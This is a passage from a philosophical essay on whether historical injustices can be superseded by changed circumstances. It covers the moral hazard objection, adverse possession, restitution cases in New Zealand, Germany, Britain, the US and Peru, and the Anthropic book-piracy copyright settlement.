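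This is a real difference, but it is a reason to keep the services running, and hospitals stay open when governments change. An Indigenous government could take over its powers one at a time, or agree to leave some of them with the central state. Reibold limits the idea of separating rights to property, but there is no obvious reason it shouldn't also work for the powers of a government. The conquest may also explain part of the difference in ability. A people that could not govern itself for 150 years will not have built a modern health service, and the state that prevented it from doing so shouldn't benefit from that.

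It is also unclear whose expectations of government should count. If Indigenous peoples had no free and equal part in deciding what the state should do, its present functions partly reflect what the settlers wanted. Murdock argues that many American institutions don't work for Indigenous or Black people at all. Waldron accepts that such failures are relevant, so his own test can count against the existing state. Where the state serves a people badly, the demands of modern government are a reason for that people to govern itself. Waldron's argument about sovereignty seems to be the weakest part of his position.

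### What settled expectations add

Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, argues that Waldron has neglected a consideration that would strengthen his case. Loewe points out that over generations citizens form expectations about where they may live and what is theirs, and that the state confirms these expectations through its institutions. Waldron had mentioned the hardship of disappointing them, but Loewe goes further, holding that they are legitimate and that nobody who wants to rectify an old injustice may disregard them. Truccone summarises the position as giving these expectations precedence over historical claims for the return of territory. Loewe still supports compensation, but would base it on the present consequences of past injustices, assessed within a general theory of justice.

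Much depends on what makes an expectation legitimate. If state backing is enough, a government can take land, register new titles, sell the plots and later cite the buyers' expectations as a reason not to return the land. States have also backed the expectations of Indigenous peoples. The British Crown promised in 1840 to protect Māori property, and Canada's constitution has recognised existing Aboriginal and treaty rights since 1982. Someone who bought land in British Columbia after 1982 had at least some warning that the title might be open to challenge.

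Loewe's argument is strongest for a family that bought its house in good faith and would lose it if the land were returned. But the family's expectations do not excuse the state from paying the people it wronged, and some forms of redress do not affect anyone's title to land. In the same issue of *Res Publica*, Zara Goldstone proposes that former colonial powers should offer migration rights to people from their former colonies as part of reparations.

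### What would defeat the thesis

Patton, Reibold and Montero argue for limits on how much of an old title can lapse, and Hendrix argues for limits on when it is fair to insist that it has lapsed. Someone could agree with all four and still think that changed circumstances can end an injustice. If Sanderson, Murdock and Spinner-Halev are right about the facts, this hasn't happened in many of the places where Waldron thought it might have. The objection to his argument about sovereignty could succeed completely without affecting his claims about land.

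To defeat the thesis itself, a critic would have to show that present circumstances never affect whether it is just to keep something. A strict follower of Nozick can say this about property titles, though even Nozick makes an exception for catastrophes. An argument like Christie's could have the same result for Indigenous land if some peoples live under laws by which they can never lose their land, and if those laws also bind the settlers. Christie doesn't argue that they do, and shows only that writers on supersession have rarely asked. In *A Kantian Argument for Sovereignty Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, Thomason (2016) avoids the thesis by arguing that Indigenous sovereignty is a necessary part of a Kantian political order and not a remedy for past injustice. If that is right, supersession can't affect the claim to sovereignty, because that claim never depended on the past.

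Waldron's argument also doesn't apply to some wrongs. He starts from the premise that circumstances affect what people may justly acquire. This is true of land and water, since a share that is excessive in a good year may be necessary in a drought. But population growth and bad weather can't make it just to own another person or to rank one people below another in law. Those arrangements remain unjust until somebody ends them. Colonial governments often both took a people's land and denied its members equal standing. Changed circumstances might one day end their claim to some of the land, but couldn't justify continuing to treat them as inferiors.

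## Does the thesis reward people who plan an injustice?

If claims to land can lapse but unequal laws can't become just, a government that wants other people's land could conclude that it should take the land now and repeal the unequal laws later. Before they send in the soldiers, the ministers who want the valley for data centres might predict that in fifty years millions of people will depend on the power stations, the farmers' grandchildren will have good incomes, and perhaps nobody will have to give anything back. Anyone planning to seize property or power during an AI transition could make a similar forecast.

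### Judging an injustice while it is happening

Before 2004, Waldron wrote mainly about wrongs more than a century old, which people can now only respond to. In his article on the Israeli settlements, he moves from this *ex post* view, after the event, to an *ex ante* one. He considers a seizure that the people carrying it out, or others, can still stop, and asks what its long-term moral effect will be.

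He thinks both sides in that conflict already have something like supersession in mind. Many settlers expect the settlements to become more legitimate over time, and their opponents want to act soon because they fear the same thing. Both may only be predicting what the rest of the world will come to accept, but people's attitudes are partly moral, and they may come to accept the settlements because they believe something like the supersession thesis.

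Waldron assumes throughout that building the settlements has been unjust. On his account, settlers have taken land under cover of a military occupation, in breach of international law. The authorities have demanded arbitrary formal proof of title from Palestinians, or requisitioned land for security and then passed it to settlers. They have also divided water, roads and police protection unfairly, and imposed heavy burdens on Arab inhabitants, from limits on movement to, at worst, something close to ethnic cleansing. Waldron also assumes that expelling the Palestinian refugees was wrong. He doesn't allow arguments for supersession to drop these assumptions, because supersession requires an original injustice.

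He concludes that Israel should stop building the settlements and dismantle those it has built, even though changed circumstances might one day make it just to keep them.

On the right of return, he sets aside claims to property and considers only whether refugees may come back to live. He imagines as many as a million returning, which he thinks would make Israel more like other multi-ethnic states without ending its Jewish majority in the medium term. He asks, but does not settle, whether avoiding that change is a strong enough reason to refuse an otherwise compelling right. The answer depends partly on whether every people is entitled to its own state. Many philosophers deny this, and most peoples do have to share one. But he also distinguishes a people who would like to live together from one that nearly perished while living among others, and he thinks that if any people has a right to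 do what is necessary to maintain a secure homeland, the Jewish people does.

### The moral hazard objection

*Moral hazard* is an incentive to do wrong that arises because the wrongdoer expects to keep the gain. Many people's first objection to the thesis, Waldron says, is that it offers "a reward for injustice, provided that the injustice can be sustained for long enough". Spelled out, the argument is:

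1. If people accept the supersession thesis, someone who takes a thing unjustly has a better chance of keeping it, because others may stop demanding it back once circumstances change.
2. A better chance of keeping the gain makes some people more likely to do the wrong.
3. People should do everything possible to prevent injustice.
4. So they should reject the thesis, or at least act as though it were false.

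The conclusion is about what people should accept, so it doesn't show that the thesis is false. Similarly, it may be true that the police in some town solve very few burglaries, even if it would be better for burglars not to know this.

Waldron first notes that time alone doesn't supersede an injustice, so people who simply hold on to stolen land can't count on keeping it justly. This might discourage a planner who has to hope for a change he can't control, such as a drought. But Waldron also accepts that wrongdoers can create some of the relevant circumstances themselves, as F did by raising children beside G's waterhole. A planner can bring in families, build towns and make it hard for anyone to leave. The Israeli settlers fail Waldron's test largely because Israel would take them back. By the same test, a ruthless government could strengthen its settlers' claim by announcing that it would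 never let them return.

He also says that the thesis offers "redemptive hope" only to people who know that what they are doing is unjust and do it anyway, not to settlers who think they are doing no wrong. This limits the problem, since people who believe in their cause need no extra incentive. But the objection was about people who knowingly act unjustly, including the ministers who want the valley.

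The reply he considers most important is that the thesis doesn't change the duty to stop or reverse an injustice while it is still unjust. So a minister can't use the thesis to defend sending in the soldiers, and a judge who hears the farmers' case a year later can't use it to turn them away. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the thesis permits the seizure, but a weaker one to the objection, which is about what people will do. Ministers who have already decided to ignore justice won't change their minds on hearing again that the seizure is unjust. The duty to reverse the seizure will deter them only if they expect somebody to act on that duty. The duty also gives them a reason to stall, by appealing every judgment and appointing slow commissions until the farmers' claim has lapsed.

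Waldron adds that foreseeable supersession makes the wrong worse while it is happening. Farmers who expect their grandchildren to have no claim will suffer more than farmers who expect to go home, which is a further reason to help them at once. That seems true, but it is an odd defence of the thesis, since the farmers despair partly because they expect people to accept the thesis. They also have a reason to fight now, when they might otherwise have waited for a court. Waldron himself says that the settlements might succeed, and that this is one reason Palestinian militants attack them.

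### Using injustice to deter injustice

Even if these replies fail and accepting the thesis does encourage some seizures, Waldron thinks that nobody should reject it for that reason. Once justice requires G to share its waterhole, driving F away to frighten other invaders would be unjust to F. He compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes, and calls it "an offensive use of injustice as a means". If the result is a moral hazard, he says, justice requires people to put up with it.

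The comparison is convincing for F's children, who have done nothing wrong and would die of thirst. It is much less convincing for the adults who planned the invasion, because taking a burglar's loot is not like hanging an innocent man. But a rule that penalised only the planners would leave part of the incentive in place, because people also seize land for their children or their nation.

The reply also depends on whether justice *requires* F to have a certain amount of water or only *permits* it. If G may justly give F either an equal share or only enough to live on, G does F no injustice by choosing the smaller amount to discourage invasions. G may then consider deterrence when setting the terms on which F stays, but may not deny F's children drinking water to deter others.

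It is sometimes permissible to let innocent people suffer for the sake of deterrence. The British government refuses to pay ransoms because payments encourage kidnapping, even though a payment might save a hostage's life. Defenders of this policy can say that hostages have no right to a ransom payment. The reply about the innocent man works only if F has a right to what G would withhold.

In a footnote, Waldron concedes that his argument relies on a "non-constructivist" view of justice, on which people may not adjust the demands of justice to get a better system overall. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen in support. Suppose surgeons will work longer hours only for very high pay, and the longer hours make the poor healthier. A constructivist can say that the high pay is just, because a rule allowing it is best for the poor. Cohen thought that paying the surgeons might be sensible but wouldn't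 make the inequality just.

Meyer and Waligore suggest treating the thesis as part of a public conception of justice, a set of principles that everyone knows about and that is meant to guide behaviour. Any plausible set will probably tempt somebody to do wrong, but some will be worse than others, and people can consider this when choosing among them. They could accept the thesis and still announce in advance that anyone who takes land by force, and later can't be expected to leave, will hold it on the least generous terms that justice allows.

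This suggestion can largely be reconciled with Cohen's view. Cohen distinguished principles of justice from the rules a society adopts to regulate its affairs, and thought that such rules may reasonably reflect incentives. Courts need such rules because they can't work out from scratch what justice requires in every land dispute. So even if Waldron is right about the nature of justice, legislators may consider how their rules on old claims will affect people thinking of committing new wrongs. The two views conflict only when the rule that deters best would do a serious injustice to somebody innocent, and in that case Waldron's reply seems right.

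### What a planner could expect to gain

Waldron's later view is that a claim to compensation survives supersession. This provides another answer to the objection, because a planner who hopes to keep the land must also expect to owe compensation.

Suppose the ministers value the valley at £100 million, and that clearing it would cost £20 million. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that the state will keep it for good. Whether or not it does, the state will owe £80 million for the seizure and for the years of wrongful possession. If *q* is the chance that it ever has to pay, then in millions of pounds:

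expected gain = (0.6 × 100) − (*q* × 80) − 20 = 40 − 80*q*

Now suppose people reject the supersession thesis and never stop pressing for the land's return. The chance of keeping the land might fall to 30 per cent, and the expected gain would become 10 − 80*q*.

| Chance of having to pay | If people accept the thesis | If people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| None | £40 million gain | £10 million gain |
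| 25 per cent | £20 million gain | £10 million loss |
| 50 per cent | nothing | £30 million loss |
| 100 per cent | £40 million loss | £70 million loss |

Where people accept the thesis, the debt gives the seizure an expected loss only if the state is more likely than not to pay. The thesis still adds £30 million to the expected gain in every row, so compensation offsets the extra incentive without removing it. When the chance of paying is 25 per cent, acceptance of the thesis turns an expected loss into an expected gain.

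The size of this effect depends on how much the thesis changes the chance of keeping the land. Governments that send soldiers to clear a valley probably think little about how philosophers will judge it fifty years later. If the thesis raised the chance only from 58 to 60 per cent, it would add £2 million.

The debt may also worry the ministers less than one would expect from these figures. If it grows at 3 per cent a year, £80 million becomes about £351 million after fifty years. But if the ministers discount future costs at 8 per cent a year, they will value that at only about £7.5 million today. They will also probably be dead by then, and taxpayers will have to pay.

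The expected debt also depends on who can claim it. If only injured people have claims, the non-identity problem may rule out everyone born after the seizure, except perhaps those who inherit a claim. The state could then owe much less by waiting for the original victims to die. Waiting might fail if Lambrecht is right that being wronged is enough for a claim, though the ministers could not derive from this a figure to compare with the value of the valley.

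### The last of the carbon budget

People can benefit from supersession without using military force. In *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, Truccone-Borgogno (2022; now publishing as Truccone) imagines two equally large groups, the industrialised North and the developing South. Together they can emit 300 units of greenhouse gases over three generations without endangering anyone's basic needs. Per generation, each group's fair share is 50 units, and it needs at least 25.

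| Generation | North emits | South emits | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Present | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Future | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 175 | 125 | |

The North's past generation emits twice its share. If the North had to make up for this out of its own allowance, all of the last 50 units would belong to the South. But the North's future generation can't meet its basic needs without any emissions, so Truccone-Borgogno concludes that it may use 25 of them. The South's future generation loses half of what it was entitled to, through no fault of its own. It may still have a claim to compensation, such as help in adapting to a warmer climate.

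The North's past generation used an extra 50 units, which left the North's descendants and the South's descendants with 25 fewer units each. Supersession therefore lets the North shift half the loss from its overuse onto the South. If people rejected supersession, the whole loss would fall on the North's descendants, who would then lack what they need to live.

Waldron's waterholes dried up in a natural disaster, whereas here people caused the whole shortage. Truccone-Borgogno answers that the North's past generation only partly caused it, because everyone else's innocent emissions also helped use up the budget. This isn't very persuasive, since everyone else kept to their shares and there would have been enough if the North had too. Waldron's point about F's children is a better answer. The North's future generation didn't cause the shortage, and it needs energy regardless of who did.

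The conclusion holds only if emissions continue as usual. Truccone-Borgogno cites research from 2017 suggesting that 139 countries could technically meet 80 per cent of their energy demand without fossil fuels by 2030, and all of it by 2050. If the North could live on clean energy, its needs would give it no claim to the South's units. So the South's right depends partly on whether the North's present generation invests in clean energy, and that generation can strengthen its descendants' claim by not investing.

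Truccone-Borgogno sees "perverse incentives" of this kind even on the view that people have no rights until they exist. On that view, if only 50 units are left for everybody when the South's future generation is born, that generation never has a right to 50 units. No right is superseded, but the effect is much the same, because people alive today can prevent the right from arising by carrying on as before.

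### Squatters who become owners

Under the long-standing doctrine of *adverse possession*, someone who had no right to enter another person's land can become its owner by occupying it until the time limit for suing to recover it has passed. The conditions vary among American states, but *Adverse Possession* (2020) lists the usual ones. The occupier must actually possess the land, exclusively and continuously, for a period fixed by statute. The possession must be open and "hostile", which usually means the owner hasn't given permission. Some places also require the occupier to have paid the taxes on the land.

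Defenders of adverse possession say it prompts idle owners to use their land or sell it, and clears away old claims before the evidence is lost. It also protects buyers and lenders who relied on appearances. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes compared a long-standing occupier to a tree whose roots have grown to fit the cleft of a rock. Stake (2001), in *The Uneasy Case for Adverse Possession*, connects this image with loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a thing more than failing to gain it. Stake does not find the case for the doctrine overwhelming, but thinks it still serves a useful purpose.

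Several of these arguments resemble Waldron's argument about attachment and expectations, and the doctrine creates a similar moral hazard. The hazard is worse in one respect, because a squatter knows exactly how long to wait, whereas nobody can control when a drought will happen. But the law also has safeguards that the supersession thesis lacks. Possession must be open, so an owner who checks on the land has years in which to sue.

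English law adds a further safeguard for registered land. An occupier can apply to become the owner after ten years, but if the registered owner objects, the occupier must meet one of three conditions, as Excello Law's *The End Date of Adverse Possession* explains. One is that the occupier reasonably believed for at least ten years that the land was theirs. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court heard the case of the Ridleys, who had reasonably believed this only until around February 2018, some time before they applied. The court decided unanimously that any ten years of reasonable belief during the possession is enough, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Adverse possession and the period of reasonable belief* (2025). Honest occupiers therefore don't lose their claim by finding out the truth before they apply.

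A condition that protected only people who honestly believed they owned the land would exclude the ministers who cleared the valley, since they knew whose land it was. The farmers couldn't be blamed for failing to sue if the courts of the day wouldn't have heard them. The condition might still protect a company that bought the data centres decades later in good faith. But ministers who foresaw this could sell the land early to an honest buyer and keep the price. To take away that profit, courts would have to recover the money from the seller even after the farmers' claim to the land had ended.

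## How have past changes of regime dealt with earlier expropriation?

Governments that inherited expropriations from an earlier regime have often divided the loss instead of reversing the taking, much as a court does when it lets an honest buyer keep stolen land and makes the seller hand over the price. They have left many present holders in place, as Waldron would expect, and have paid the people who lost out far less than their losses. The sums depended more on budgets and bargaining than on any theory of justice, and in one case the money went to the wrongdoers.

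### Ngāi Tahu

Waldron argues that New Zealand has changed too much since the nineteenth century for Māori land simply to be returned. But Ngāi Tahu sought redress before most of those changes. Ngāi Tahu (1998) date their claim to 1849, when Matiaha Tiramorehu petitioned the Crown to set aside the reserves it had agreed to. The tribe had signed contracts of sale, so its complaint was mainly about the price and how little land it had kept, roughly a thousandth of the total.

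In *The Ngai Tahu Report 1991*, the Waitangi Tribunal upheld much of Ngāi Tahu's claim. The tribe had argued that the Crown promised to reserve a tenth of the land in the Ōtākou purchase of 1844. The Tribunal found no written evidence from the time of such a promise. But as the Otago Daily Times reported, it held that the Crown had breached the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi by providing neither tenths nor any other adequate reserves.

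Negotiations began that September, and the two sides disagreed about what the money was for. According to Fisher's *Quantification of Loss* (2017), Ngāi Tahu saw the matter as one of property rights and wanted a sum based on what the tribe had lost. The Treasury instead tried to work out the cost of raising the tribe's members to the country's median level of prosperity. The tribe was applying a historical principle and the Treasury an end-state one. Ngāi Tahu rejected the Treasury's approach, but hurried to enrol as many members as possible to show the Crown how extensive their needs were.

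The tribe estimated its loss using the land's "prairie value", meaning what the land would have been worth in the early 1990s in its original state. For 34.5 million acres, this was about NZ$13 billion. The tribe asked for a tenth of that, because the Tribunal had said that reserving a tenth of the land would have greatly benefited the tribe. This method avoids much of the difficulty over Ellen's farm because it ignores whatever anyone has done with the land since, so nobody has to guess how Ngāi Tahu would have used it.

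| Proposal | Sum | Share of prairie value |
|---|---|---|
| Ngāi Tahu's request, early February 1992 | $1.3 billion | 10 per cent |
| The Crown's reply | $100 million | 0.8 per cent |
| Ngāi Tahu's compromise, end of February 1992 | $650 million | 5 per cent |
| A package from the Crown's Treaty policy officials, July 1992 | $200 million | 1.5 per cent |
| The settlement, signed in 1997 | $170 million | 1.3 per cent |

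The Crown never explained its figure of $100 million, and ministers never accepted the $200 million figure from their officials. The final figure of $170 million came from two earlier agreements. The Crown had settled Māori fishing claims for that sum in 1992 and agreed the same sum with Waikato-Tainui, another tribal group, in 1995. In 1994 the government also tried to limit the total for all settlements to $1 billion, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. Ngāi Tahu's lead negotiator, Tipene O'Regan, complained that this set the tribes against one another in a "lolly scramble", a game in which children grab for sweets that an adult has thrown.

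Fisher reports an estimate that the settlement was worth less than 1 per cent of what the Crown improperly acquired. The estimate must include more than the bare land, because the $170 million settlement was slightly over 1 per cent of the prairie value. But both comparisons assume that Ngāi Tahu should have kept everything. If the wrong lay in the missing reserves, it is fairer to compare the settlement with the value of the tenth the tribe asked for, and it was about 13 per cent of that value.

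The settlement also included terms beyond the headline sum. The Crown apologised and restored the name Aoraki to the country's highest mountain, which is now officially Aoraki/Mount Cook. According to Te Ara's *The Waitangi Tribunal claim*, the tribe gained rights to buy certain Crown assets, but private owners didn't have to give up any land. The Crown insisted that the settlement be full and final, but accepted a clause that keeps the tribe's share in proportion to the total for all Treaty settlements. Scoop's *Ngāi Tahu & Waikato-Tainui payments* records a payment of $18.7 million to Ngāi Tahu under this clause in 2018.

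Some neighbouring tribes lost out in the settlement. About ten years later, the NZ Herald reported that Ngāti Apa, Ngāti Kuia and Rangitāne could no longer recover their interests in land that the law had defined as Ngāi Tahu's. The Tribunal urged the Crown to negotiate compensation with the affected tribes. A government that settles with a people has to decide who belongs to that people and where their land ends, and a mistake about either can wrong someone else.

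### Germany after 1990

East Germany had been through two rounds of expropriation before it joined the Federal Republic in October 1990. Between 1945 and 1949, the authorities in the Soviet occupation zone broke up large estates and gave much of the land to small farmers and refugees. After 1949, the new East German state took more land and buildings. The two German governments addressed both rounds in a declaration of June 1990, which the European Court of Human Rights described in *Von Maltzan and Others v. Germany* (2005). Former owners or their heirs would in principle get back what the East German state had taken, but the expropriations of 1945 to 1949 would stand.

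Suppose one family lost its farm in 1948 and its neighbours lost theirs in 1950. After 1990 the neighbours could claim their farm back, but they would receive compensation instead if the land had since gone to housing, business or public use, or if an East German had acquired it in good faith. These exceptions resemble the reasons Waldron and Reibold give for letting a claim to restitution lapse. The family that lost its farm in 1948 had no right to get its land back, even if nobody lived on it or used it.

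The Federal Constitutional Court upheld this difference in April 1991. It said the earlier expropriations rested on the authority of the Soviet occupiers and took place before the West German constitution existed, so the Federal Republic wasn't responsible for them. It also accepted evidence from ministers and senior officials that the Soviet Union had agreed to unification only on condition that Germany did not reverse the earlier expropriations. The East German government had also wanted to keep social peace among people living on the redistributed land.

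Former owners later argued that the Soviet Union had never set any such condition. In 1996 the Constitutional Court rejected this challenge as well, because the government had wide discretion in the negotiations and could reasonably treat the expropriations as irreversible. That was a reason to sign the treaty, and a strong one if unification depended on it, but it doesn't show that the claims to the land had lapsed. By Reibold's test, the state should have returned the part of the land that public authorities still owned, since no one would have lost a home or livelihood. The court thought that public ownership gave the former owners no stronger claim to compensation.

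A 1994 law set the compensation for both groups. It multiplied the official value of the property, usually that of 1935, by a fixed factor. It then reduced larger claims more steeply, by 30 per cent between DM10,000 and DM20,000, by 80 per cent between DM100,000 and DM500,000, and by 95 per cent above DM3 million. The state paid in bonds redeemable in instalments from 2004. Companies that had lost land before 1949 received nothing, although their shareholders could claim.

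Several former owners asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the law because people who got their property back often did much better than those who received payments. In November 2000 the judges unanimously agreed that the state could treat the two groups differently. Returning property helped to create a new system of ownership in the east, while payments competed with the cost of rebuilding it. Property prices had risen sharply, and many of the returned buildings were in poor condition. But the judges split four to four over the steep reductions in payments, so the law survived under the court's rules. The four who objected were mainly worried about owners of ordinary houses, whose claims fell between DM90,000 and DM500,000 and who would get less than half of an already modest valuation.

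The other four pointed out that many East Germans had lost their freedom, their health or their careers, which the state couldn't simply give back. Arguments about stolen land usually give this too little attention. When a state has limited money, the heirs of a landowner may not deserve to come before someone who spent years in prison. This supports modest payments to the heirs, but it also counts against giving their neighbours a whole farm, as the German scheme did.

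Seventy-one claimants then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared their applications inadmissible in March 2005. It said that taking someone's property is in principle a single act that doesn't create a continuing violation. The claimants therefore owned nothing in 1990 that Germany could have taken from them, and German law gave them no "legitimate expectation" of return or higher payment. The Convention doesn't generally require a state to give back property it acquired before joining.

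Waldron treats wrongful possession as a continuing wrong, at least morally, whereas in the court's view there was no continuing wrong to supersede. But the court was deciding what the Convention covers, and it called the claimants' hope of recovering their property understandable.

After unification, Germany also passed a law that took land, without compensation, from some heirs of the "new farmers", the small farmers who had received plots in the land reform. A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for the heirs in January 2004. Deutsch's *Expropriation without Compensation* explains that the court's Grand Chamber reversed that ruling in *Case of Jahn and Others v. Germany* (2005) and found no violation of their property rights. Some heirs of both the original owners and the new farmers were therefore left without the land after 1990.

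### Britain in 1833

When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Taxpayers finished paying off the debt from this compensation in 2015. The roughly 800,000 people who had been enslaved received nothing, and most of them had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838 under a system Parliament called apprenticeship.

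Supporters of the payment said that Parliament had recognised and encouraged slave owning for generations. If the whole nation was guilty, they argued, the planters shouldn't bear the whole cost of ending slavery. The planters and their creditors also had enough power, in Parliament and in the colonies, to obstruct abolition if they got nothing.

The argument about Parliament's encouragement resembles Loewe's appeal to settled expectations, but state backing could not have made it legitimate to expect to go on owning other people. And if the nation was guilty, it was guilty of wronging the enslaved people, which is a reason to pay them.

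The argument about power is more convincing, but it supports something closer to a ransom than to compensation, because paying a kidnapper doesn't mean admitting that he was entitled to the hostage. At about £25 for each person freed, the payment may well have been worth making. But the argument doesn't explain why Parliament paid the freed people nothing, or why they had to contribute years of further unpaid work.

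### The slaveholders' grandsons

American slaveholders lost their slaves in the Civil War without compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution then barred any claim for the loss. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses this case to study how long a sudden loss of wealth affects a family. If such effects fade within a few generations, descendants may eventually have little left to complain of, even without redress.

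Ager and colleagues compared white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more wealth by 1870. Their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the comparison households by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. In the abstract of an earlier version, the researchers wrote that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in education and occupation. In the published version they report only that the grandsons caught up, which is the safer finding.

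The study's explanation for this recovery makes the result less encouraging. It suggests that slaveholding families recovered partly through marriage and their connections to other elite families, and finds that inherited skills and talent for business mattered less. Newly freed people had no such connections, and Southern states later denied most of them the vote and decent schools. The study doesn't follow their families, so its evidence that a privileged group can recover from losing a fortune doesn't show that the victims of an injustice recover from it.

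If anything, the finding complicates redress, because taking back what wrongdoers gained may do little to reduce their grandchildren's advantages if the family keeps its social position. It may also deter people planning such wrongs less than one would hope, if they care mostly about their grandchildren.

### Forced labour in Peru

Some evidence suggests that a wrong can affect people for much longer. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish authorities in what are now Peru and Bolivia ran a system of forced labour called the *mita*. More than 200 Indigenous communities within its boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica, while communities outside the boundary were exempt.

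Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, used that boundary to estimate the system's effects today. This method, called regression discontinuity, relies on the assumption that places just inside and just outside a boundary are alike except for what the boundary determined. Dell studied a stretch in southern Peru where both sides have similar elevations and where Spanish officials had set similar taxes in 1572, just before the *mita* began. Dell excluded the city of Cusco because its prosperity is probably due in part to its past as the Inca capital.

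In a 2001 household survey, consumption was around 25 per cent lower in the districts that had sent workers under the *mita*. In a 2005 census of schoolchildren's heights, stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common there. If the *mita* caused these differences, its effects were still large nearly two centuries after it ended.

The size of the effect on consumption is uncertain, though. Dell used three methods to separate the boundary's effect from gradual differences between one part of the country and another. Under the most flexible method, for districts within 100 kilometres of the boundary, the results are compatible with consumption inside the boundary being anywhere from about half as high as outside to about a tenth higher. Dell acknowledged that the household survey is too small to give precise estimates with such flexible methods. The data on children's heights come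 from a much larger sample and give more precise results.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that this difficulty affects a whole field of research. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, which can make unrelated characteristics look connected. In their simulations, they scattered 250 imaginary towns at random and gave each town two unrelated characteristics. A common statistical test found an apparently significant link in 38 per cent of the simulations, compared with about 5 per cent for a reliable test.

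Conley and Kelly then reanalysed 30 well-known studies of how the past affects the present, including Dell's result on consumption. In the original analysis, there was about a 0.1 per cent chance of a result that strong if the *mita* had no effect. Under their method the chance was 19 per cent, too high to rule out coincidence. They didn't retest Dell's finding on children's heights. Only two of the 30 results stayed significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Conley and Kelly stress that they haven't disproved any of these studies. They conclude that the available data often can't show whether history's effects are large or trivial.

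Other research suggests that some of the *mita*'s effects lasted longer than others. *Did the colonial mita cause a population collapse?* (2021), which compares surnames on either side of the boundary, finds that the system devastated the native-born male population through death and flight. But researchers writing on the blog Broadstreet found that communities under forced labour began to regain population after about a century and had recovered before independence. If many families fled, some of the victims' descendants now live outside the boundary, so comparing districts only roughly compares victims' descendants with everyone else.

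Even if Dell's estimates are right, they don't measure how much worse off people today are than they would have been without the injustice. Outside the boundary, much of the land belonged to haciendas, large estates with a workforce tied to them. Dell thinks hacienda owners protected the people there from the state and lobbied successfully for roads, though not out of concern for the poor. The study therefore compares communities that the state forced into the mines with communities that were often under landlords, and it doesn't show how either would have done if nobody had coerced them.

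Dell attributes the lasting effects of the *mita* partly to later governments. Soon after it ended, Peru abolished the communal landholding common in the affected districts but didn't give peasants titles they could enforce. Confiscations, rebellions and banditry followed in those districts in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. If this explains today's poverty, the old wrong persisted partly because it left people exposed to new wrongs. Spinner-Halev's phrase "enduring injustice" may fit Peru better than the idea of a single harm that slowly fades.

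### When a settlement works

These cases give some guidance about which settlements a government can carry out. In New Zealand and Germany, the state protected private owners or good-faith buyers, limited what it would pay, and used its own assets for some of the redress. The New Zealand case also shows that a claim can be settled after long neglect. Ngāi Tahu settled theirs 149 years after the first petition, when the descendants of the buyers and the sellers had long been living side by side.

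A settlement can work and still be unjust. British abolition was acceptable to the parties with power and ended slavery in the colonies without a war, but enslaved people, who had the strongest claim, had no part in the bargain. The sum a government is willing to pay is poor evidence of what it owes, and so is the claimants' acceptance of that sum.

The studies of persistence can't supply the missing answer either. On Harrison's account of reparation, children in a *mita* district have a stronger claim if they are shorter because of forced labour, but on Lambrecht's they might have a claim even if they were as tall as other children.

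Ngāi Tahu agreed to a full and final settlement, but they negotiated it with the party that owed the money, which also decided how much was available. Fisher writes that their estimate of the loss will be proof of the "substantial discounts" that tribes accepted so that they could begin to develop and heal. A creditor who freely accepts 13 per cent of a debt has no claim to the rest, so whether such a discount ends the moral claim as well as the legal one depends on how free the tribe was to refuse it.

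## What injustices could be committed on the way to a world with AGI?

Clearing the valley is a familiar kind of wrong, because governments used soldiers to take land long before there was demand for data centres. Other acts during an AI transition may be harder to judge, because it is unclear who the victims are or what they have lost. One such act has already led to a settlement, and as with Ngāi Tahu's settlement, there is doubt about how much a payment resolves.

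### Books copied to train models

In 2021 and 2022 the AI company Anthropic downloaded about seven million copies of books from two pirate websites, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). Three authors later sued. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired the books from pirates. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book for about 482,000 books, and owners have filed claims for about 91 per cent of them.

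The court gave final approval to the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first instalment is about 70 per cent of each award, and the rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors began receiving $2,203.56 a book in late November.

Restitution makes little sense here, because the authors never lost their books. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm on the authors' side, reports in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that besides paying them, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The company gains no licence for future training, and authors keep any claims they have over what its models write. Anthropic also certified that it hadn't used the files in any commercial model, but ABC News says it used them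 to train its chatbot, Claude. Destroying the files undoes much of the wrong if the certification is accurate, but if ABC News is right, the company has kept a benefit that nobody has measured.

Nozick would probably side with the authors. He thought inventors could hold patents because nobody would have had the invention without them. But he thought a patent shouldn't bind someone who later invents the same thing independently. Hardly anyone independently writes the same novel, so a novelist's claim looks stronger than an inventor's. Some other libertarians reject copyright altogether, because copying leaves the owner with everything she had. Under an end-state principle, the copying matters only if it changes how well authors, readers and other people end up living.

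Even people who agree that Anthropic wronged the authors could think $3,000 a book is far too much or far too little. Anthropic could presumably have trained on a book lawfully if it had bought a copy. If a copy costs $20, the payment is 150 times the loss by that baseline. But if authors have a moral right to refuse, the baseline is what each would have charged for permission, and some would have refused at any price. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 a book for wilful copying, but the authors settled for a fiftieth of that, partly to avoid years of appeals.

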